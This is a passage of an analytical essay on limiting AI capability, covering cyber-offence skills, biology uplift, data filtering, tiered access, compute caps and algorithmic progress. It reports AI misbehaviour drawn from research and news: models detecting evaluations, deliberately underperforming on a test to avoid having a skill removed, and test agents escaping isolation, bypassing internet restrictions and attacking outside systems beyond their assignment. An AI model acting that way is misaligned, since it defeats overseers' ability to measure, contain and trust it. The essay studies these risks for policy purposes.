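| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, developers first improved every skill at once by making models bigger. Later they built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These outperformed earlier models by more on some tests than on others. He concludes that AI abilities are becoming more diverse.

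The final 64% is very weak evidence for this. Four models with random scores on four tests would give the first component about 60% on average, because so few points usually lie close to some line. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. With seven or eight models, random scores would give it about 50%, so the 80% and 92% reflect a real common factor. The fall from 92% to 80% may be due as much to which models he had scores for as to any change in AI.

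Such correlations are also inflated when the models come from different years. A 2019 model scores badly on every test and a 2025 model scores well on nearly every test, so any two tests will correlate even if developers improved each skill separately. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a trend line to each test's scores over time and keeping only how far each model fell above or below it. On five tests, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor therefore remains after the correction, though some of the remainder may reflect money, because developers release cheap small models alongside expensive large ones and the small ones do worse on every test.

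Skills could be separable even if scores on them were perfectly correlated. Epoch's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on every task, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but only in the contingent world can a developer avoid a dangerous skill by not doing the work that produces it.

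Epoch AI sees some evidence for both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep one, because training to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries. A more direct test would be to check whether a dangerous skill appears in a model that nobody trained for it.

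### Finding faults in software

Anthropic calls Claude Mythos Preview's strength in security a "direct result" of its broader ability, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find faults in it. The company's security researchers wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" (quoted by the investor Tunguz), and credited general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

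Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic does not publish its training data. Large-scale programming practice must include many bugs and repairs, so a model may get a good deal of relevant training even if it is "not explicitly" trained in the skill. If ordinary programming practice is enough to produce the skill, a developer who wanted to avoid it would have to give up a large part of what customers pay for.

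In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute independently tested the model on tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended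 ones.

It is difficult to remove an AI system's ability to exploit software faults while keeping its ability to repair them, because both tasks begin in the same way. A programmer repairing a fault first works out what the code assumes, for instance that a name will never be longer than 64 letters. She looks for an input that breaks the assumption and runs the program to see whether it fails. Then she judges how serious the failure is, since it may only stop the program or may let a stranger read other people's records. An attacker has to do all of this too. The programmer then rewrites the code and checks that everything else still works, while the attacker builds an exploit, which is a reliable way of using the fault against a real system.

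For a while, some models were good at the shared steps but bad at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two new academic benchmarks. In the first, models received 41 already repaired faults in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Every model could trigger the faults, but with the standard software only Mythos Preview ever took full control of the program, doing so for 21 faults. In the second, models had two hours for each of 898 faults in widely used software, with some of the usual protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended fault in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Opus 4.6, which is only a few months older, could therefore help programmers with faults that it could rarely exploit.

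A model that can't build exploits is less useful for repairing software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Mythos seems to raise fewer false alarms partly because it can check whether a suspected fault is real by trying to exploit it. This saves people a lot of time when a project receives hundreds of reports. Removing only the exploit-building skill would make the model safer, but people would have to do more of the checking.

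Epoch's review is sceptical about some of the excitement. It combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and the evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and weaker models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview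 found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

On the sceptical reading, Mythos Preview is less exceptional, but the useful and dangerous skills are no easier to separate. If weaker models that anyone could rent could already find most of these faults, then the ability to find them, which the useful and dangerous skills share, appeared at a lower level of general ability than Anthropic's announcement suggests.

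The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, raises a different objection: Mythos is no better at biology than the previous model and is "tuned to particular things". In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic says that it is more capable in general, but that its risk profile for chemical and biological weapons is "effectively similar" to that of earlier models. Marcus has a point about uneven progress, since Mythos was so much better at attacking software that Anthropic withheld it from general sale, yet the company saw no comparable change in biological risk. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the deep world. But the model's programming and security skills did improve together, so the lack of similar progress in biology is little help to a ministry that wants the first without the second.

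OpenAI has since raised this skill further through specialised training. In November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious new vulnerabilities in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. In OpenAI's internal tests, it beat the general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks, even when Astra did not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Developers can therefore deliberately give a model more security skill than its general ability alone would provide. A benefits office needs a model whose reasoning and programming improve while its security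 skill stays low, and neither company's results show that anyone can build one.

### Why biology is different

A model can read payslips, apply benefit rules and write programs without knowing anything about viruses. The knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon is a small part of biology, found in a limited set of papers and manuals, and few offices need it. Anyone misusing it would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which a model cannot provide through a chat window. However, an AI agent with network access can carry out every step of an attack on software by itself.

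Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the best models of summer 2025, with the companies' safety filters off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

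Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

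So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the main result. At the upper end of the range, AI would more than double a beginner's chances. The trial is still evidence against a very large effect from these models. The models' answers were often wrong when the work required exact genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the eighth week, the people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had raised their estimate of how much it would have helped.

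The trial does not show that biology is safe from AI. Current models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, and a trial with beginners doesn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that later model as highly capable in biology research as well as security, and the company restricts it to vetted organisations partly for that reason. Biology is different because how much harm someone can do with a model also depends on laboratories and suppliers, and because the harmful knowledge is narrow enough for developers to try leaving it out.

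### Building a model without the dangerous part

The oldest way to separate skills is to build a narrow system. AlphaFold was trained only to predict the shapes of proteins, so it can't break into a payment system, whatever a user asks of it. But a narrow system can't do work outside its field, so a ministry would need a set of them, as in Drexler's picture of AI services, and people or a general model to connect them. Narrow systems can also be dangerous within their field. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a program for discovering medicines could be redirected to design toxic molecules, and that it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

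A less drastic method is to remove dangerous material from the text used to train a general model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a second program checked those documents more closely. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full set. The filtered models showed little knowledge of biological threats and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier protections.

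Filtering the training data seems to make a model hardly any less useful for office work. It does make the model less useful to people such as vaccine researchers, who need some of the material that the filter removes. The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were shown, for example in search results. A filtered clerk with free access to the web is therefore less limited than its training suggests, and the ministry would also have to restrict what the clerk can look up.

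Models of 6.9 billion parameters are tiny by current standards, and a much more intelligent one might work out what the filter removed. Drexler raised the same problem when he asked what a system could infer from the knowledge it has. In 2025 Anthropic filtered information about weapons of mass destruction from a model's training data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over chance. But in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical knowledge by filtering individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, and the method worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was as bad at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. That model was still small,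 and medicine was a stand-in for more dangerous subjects, so it is unknown how well the method would remove dangerous knowledge from a frontier model.

Filtering training data suits biology much better than software security. A developer can remove papers about particular pathogens and still have a good general model. Removing texts about hacking would not be enough, because the skill that worried Anthropic comes from understanding programs, and a filter that removed programming would ruin the model for most customers. A benefits office might still find the model useful, but it would lose something too, because AI agents often write short programs to do ordinary office work, such as matching two lists of payments.

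Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced an influential version, along with 3,668 questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The method scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and leaves the activity nearly unchanged for other text. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one percentage point. Accuracy fell much more in neighbouring subjects, such as virology and computer security, so a ministry's doctors and engineers would notice the loss before its claims officers did.

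Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) and restored 88% of the models' original accuracy. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and remove the safeguards. Adding the knowledge to a model trained on filtered data is harder, because the model never learned it. Of the methods for general models, filtering therefore comes closest to producing a bounded AI, at least for harms that depend on specific knowledge.

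### Selling one model with different safeguards

For software security, AI companies have mostly left the skill in the model and restricted who can use it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as converging on "selective access". Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Claude Mythos 5 only to chosen organisations. According to the system card for both models, Fable 5 does about as well as Mythos 5 except where its classifiers, programs that watch for dangerous use, step in. Anthropic says that in those areas Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the next pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards.

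A benchmark of complete simulated attacks in Epoch's review gives a rough idea of how much attack ability the safeguards remove. Mythos 5 carried out 36.7% of the attacks and Opus 4.8 carried out 16.6%. If the safeguards reduce Fable 5 to the level of Opus 4.8 on such tasks, they remove a little over half of that ability. Fable 5 would still score well above some models from late 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored zero.

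Safeguards block more honest requests because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) said that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", and that the company was still trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code. False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of every million programming requests come from attackers, and a classifier stops 99% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 honest ones. A setting strict enough to catch the last dangerous request would also block many more honest ones.

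Developers can reduce this problem by checking who the customer is, because they can then answer the same request differently for an attacker and a defender. Anthropic's programme has three tiers of access for security teams. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) describes OpenAI's two tiers. The Blue tier removes some of the safeguards, and the Red tier provides models specialised in security, which now include GPT-6 Cyber. Developers can also sell the result instead of the skill. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic's code-scanning product runs on Mythos 5, so customers can have their own programs checked without being able to direct the model freely.

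Vetting has weaknesses. A criminal can steal a vetted customer's account, and a vetted employee can misuse their access, which is presumably why OpenAI added identity and account checks when it released GPT-6 Cyber. Small organisations may not qualify or have time to apply. As Axios points out, AI companies also gain power over which security firms get the best tools. The Vanguard USA cites security researchers who say that the limits on OpenAI's Blue tier leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models without safeguards. If they are right, strictly limiting the best models can make software less safe when weaker models are already good enough to attack it.

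A clerk built on Fable 5 would rarely trigger the security classifiers by reading payslips and drafting decisions, so the benefits office would lose almost nothing under this arrangement. But the clerk would not be a bounded AI, because the underlying model can still attack software. If a criminal took control of the clerk and told it to break into the payment system, the ministry would depend on the classifiers to recognise the attempt.

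## Setting a ceiling on capability, and what wears it down

If developers can't separate the skill of repairing software from the skill of attacking it, they can still keep the whole model weak at both. Somebody then has to set a ceiling and keep models below it. The ceiling can be an amount of training computation, a test score, or a limit on what a deployed system may do and access.

### A cap on training computation

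Models trained with more computation are generally more capable, and an inspector can check the planned amount before training begins. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and sit in buildings that are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

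*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists Aguirre's proposed limits, measured in arithmetic operations. He would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and regulate those above 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. Aguirre would also ban processing speeds above 10²⁰ operations a second. He intends the training cap to keep AI from becoming too powerful and the speed cap to keep it from operating too quickly. To help enforce both, he wants chipmakers to build security features into their hardware, much as phone makers do.

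The speed cap would do little to limit how many copies of a model could run. A ministry could put AI clerks in every office in the country and stay within it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cap is equivalent to about 100,000 of them running at full speed. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and the hardware reaches a tenth of its full speed. A system at the cap could then run a million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second.

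Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a cap a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone could train freely below 10²². By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the cap. People could keep using them, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

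To keep secret runs small, the treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under optimistic assumptions about how much of their capacity is used, they take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Existing laws also set thresholds in training operations, but they don't ban models that exceed them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires their developers to report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic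 risks.

| Source of the rule | Training computation (operations) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU | 10²⁵ | Duties for the developer |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence or monitoring |
| California | 10²⁶ | Duties for the developer |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban |

The thousandfold gap between the two bans reflects how little anyone knows about how much computation a dangerous model requires. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because of that uncertainty and because better training methods could reduce the amount needed. They would allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

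Even the stricter cap is far too high to prevent many of the harms a ministry might worry about. GPT-2 could already flood a consultation with plausible comments, and pricing programs that learn to collude need hardly any computation. The treaty would still allow people to use models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and can do some office work, so employers could go on replacing staff. A cap on training computation is useful mainly against harms that only the strongest models can cause.

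### A threshold set by tests

Tests measure ability more directly. A developer or regulator lists dangerous abilities in advance, tests each new model for them, and stops work when one appears. The MIRI draft includes a version of this that would let the international body order a pause if a monitored training run showed worrying abilities. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses capability restraint in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The term means deliberately slowing, limiting or forgoing more capable AI. He would rather have a standard that developers must meet before each new stage than a single long pause.

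A ministry could test its AI clerk on a copy of the payment system. If the clerk fails to break in, that is some evidence that it can't, but a few failures are weak evidence. A model that succeeds in one attempt in five would fail ten in a row about 11% of the time. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

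1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Ten failures leave room for a success rate of 26%, and three hundred leave room for 1%. Even a rate of 0.5% is useful to an attacker who can try a thousand times, because at least one attempt would then succeed with a probability of more than 99%.

General measures of ability have the opposite problem, which is that models can succeed too often. METR can estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, only with enough tasks that the model fails. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached that point. In June it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed more than twentyfold, and it did not consider them robust. If a law had set a limit between the lowest and the highest, nobody could have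 said whether the model was above it.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the likelier test 83% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

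A capability ceiling based on test scores is less reliable if a model does worse on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test. The models could read a document saying that a high score would lead the developers to remove their arithmetic skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. The set-up was artificial because the document spelled out the consequence of a high score. But a rule that stops work on any model that scores too high creates a similar incentive, and the rule may well appear in a model's training data.

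Even an accurate test can come too late, because by then the dangerous model already exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training produces many copies. A developer would therefore have to stop well below the ceiling, which is difficult when a single release can bring a large jump in capability. Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many software faults as Claude Opus 4.6, so a company whose limit lay between the two would have passed it in one step. Testing models during training would give some warning, but Barnett doubts that anyone can recognise a point of no return in advance and advises governments to act early.

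### Limits on autonomy and access

An institution can restrict a model's accounts, its network connections and the steps it may take without approval, all without reducing the model's ability. This is the easiest limit to impose, since a ministry can do it without a treaty or the supplier's help. It also works against programs with almost no ability, such as Knight Capital's faulty trading program.

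In 2026, agents built by two companies gained access to outside systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

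At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

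The break-ins had different causes. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, so human error was at least part of the problem, while OpenAI's agents got past restrictions meant to contain them. All the break-ins happened in security tests, which are unlike the work of an AI clerk. But the models' skill mattered in every case. A model that didn't know how to break into a computer would have done no harm to the three organisations, however badly Anthropic had configured the tests.

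The AI Security Institute compared two models in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These figures count only completed attacks, so Sol may have attempted more than it completed. The increase is bad for the target's owner whether the newer model starts more attacks or is better at completing them.

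These cases support Mateusz's point that such controls work only on a model too weak to bypass them, so permissions can't replace a limit on ability. A ministry that uses a stronger model can add restrictions that don't depend on software, such as having its bank hold every large payment until an officer confirms it by phone. This would protect the money but not the claimants' records, because the ministry can't recall a stolen copy.

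### How fast a computation cap wears away

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed cap on training because it lets developers reach the same ability with less computation. Carlsmith quotes an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose the leading developer pauses and a rival with a share *s* of its computation continues. If the computation needed halves every *h* months, the rival reaches the leader's level after

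*T* = *h* × log₂(1/*s*)

months. With a halving time of 8 months, a rival with 10% of the leader's computation catches up in about 27 months, and one with 1% in about 53. The confidence interval for the halving time alone gives a range of 17 to 47 months for the first figure.

Most later estimates of the rate are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, and found rates higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. One later estimate is that the computation needed falls about 6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of ability with less computation than any before them, and fitted a line for each level. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the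 lines fell 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% of the leader's computation | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
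| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

None of these rates is well established. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and a line fitted to a handful of models can produce absurd results, such as the 30,000-fold a year that Epoch AI mentions. A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks its figures are too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. MIRI itself expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate a much lower rate, roughly 3.5-fold a year, at which a rival with 10% of the computation would need 22 months to catch up. That estimate includes training after the first stage, but one of its main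 inputs comes from only two families of models.

The 60-fold rate is probably too high, but the 8-month halving time is probably too slow for this purpose. The data behind that estimate end in 2023 and cover mainly the first stage of training. It is also easier for a rival to catch up than for a leader to explore new ground. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithmic progress may reduce the computation needed for existing abilities faster than it creates new ones. One reason is distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT with only 3% of the computation. A rival could distill the paused leader's model if it had access to that model's answers.

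Carlsmith adds, however, that a pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have less computation for experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements help more in larger training runs, a rival with little computation benefits less from them. Researchers may also overlook a good method because it looks unimpressive in a small experiment.

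The size of this effect is disputed. The 2024 study found that progress of this kind had been negligible, while the newer one extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on computation, researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, a cap might slow progress most in its first few years. AI systems that do AI research could speed progress up again, and restrictions on human researchers would do little to stop them.

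Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Their treaty would therefore restrict research on more capable general AI as well as training. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Research is still much harder to monitor than a large data centre, since a small team can work on an algorithm almost anywhere.

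Carlsmith proposes tightening the cap over time to account for algorithmic progress. To keep ability constant, the cap has to fall as fast as the computation needed to reach that ability. A cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations and falls 3-fold a year reaches 10²² after about four years, and one that falls 10-fold a year reaches it in two. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

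A falling cap would do little harm to a benefits office, because the training improvements that make a lower cap necessary would also let its supplier train an equally good AI clerk with less computation. But enforcing the cap would require more surveillance. If the computation needed falls 3-fold a year, one chip can do what took sixteen about two and a half years earlier, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

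Developers could also evade a cap by splitting one large training run across many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lowering the permitted size of a group, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would make inspections more intrusive, and leading AI companies keep publishing better ways to train across distant sites.

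Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could still be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI able to end the world. He considers algorithmic progress a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades. The calculation supports both views if a rival has only 1% of the leader's computation and algorithmic progress slows during the pause. If the rival has 10% and progress continues at the rate Epoch AI gives as its best guess, a fixed cap holds for about a year.

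### Getting more from a model that already exists

A cap on training does not limit how much computation people use when they run a model. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek model repair faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each. With no further training, it fixed 56% when they gave it 250 attempts at each fault and counted any success.

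Repeated attempts help most when something shows which one worked, as automatic tests did in that experiment. An attacker has a similar advantage, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. An AI clerk that drafts 250 decisions on one claim gains much less, since an officer still has to work out which draft is right. Extra computation can therefore bring a model closer to the ceiling for cyberattacks while hardly improving its work on benefit claims.

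Limiting the computation used to run a model is harder than limiting the computation used to train it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Enforcement is somewhat easier if a dangerous result takes a very large number of attempts, because the attacker then needs a large data centre, which inspectors would already be watching.

Better tools can also improve an unchanged model. In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 software faults to repair. It fixed 11% of them with an ordinary command line, and 18% when given simpler commands for finding and editing code, along with clearer error messages. The cost per fault was only slightly higher, so most of the gain came from the tools.

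A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools and amount of computation. A ministry would have to retest its AI clerk whenever the supplier changed the software around the model, even if the model itself stayed the same. Retesting after every change is impossible for an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded it can give it better tools without telling the testers.

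## How long AI stays within the window, and whether society can widen it

A ministry can keep its clerical AI weak by refusing upgrades, but it will probably have to accept a stronger system because suppliers eventually retire old models and criminals will use newer ones. How long AI stays within the capability window therefore depends on how fast the best models improve, how soon everyone else gets similar ones, and what the ministry does in the meantime to make itself harder to harm.

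### The narrow human range

Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that people overestimate how widely human intelligence varies. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so a village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and every mind that engineers might build. An AI moving steadily along this scale would spend a long time below the least able human, then pass the most able one soon after passing the least able. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). If they are right, AI would not stay long in a window between the ability of an ordinary clerk and that of an expert hacker.

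The weak step in the argument is inferring similar performance from similar brains. Two people with similar brains can differ greatly in chess skill if one has studied the game for twenty years, and engineers may need decades to bring an AI from the weaker player's level to the stronger player's.

In chess they did. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. A human beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. Programs had reached about 800 by 1957, and one called Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, so the crossing took about 49 years. (The early ratings come from a chart with no stated source. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall.)

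Programs gained about 43 points a year over those 49 years, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best had a rating of 3,558. They therefore improved at about the same pace within the human range as above it. An average player has a rating of about 1,500 and a professional about 2,200. If a job required the skill of an average player and the danger began at the skill of a professional, the window would have lasted about 16 years at 43 points a year.

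*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the range from human beginner to top player. Programs were probably better than beginners by 1987, but this is an informed guess because early programs rarely played in tournaments. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional of modest rank, in October 2015, and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 19 months later, in May 2017. The window near the top of the range can therefore be very short even when AI takes decades to cross the whole range.

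AI also crossed the human range quickly in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each one contains. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. A program passed that median in 2012. By 2015 another had passed the better of two trained annotators, who scored 94.9%. The three-year crossing looks short partly because so few people have practised the task. If thousands had made a career of it, as they have with chess, the best human score might be higher.

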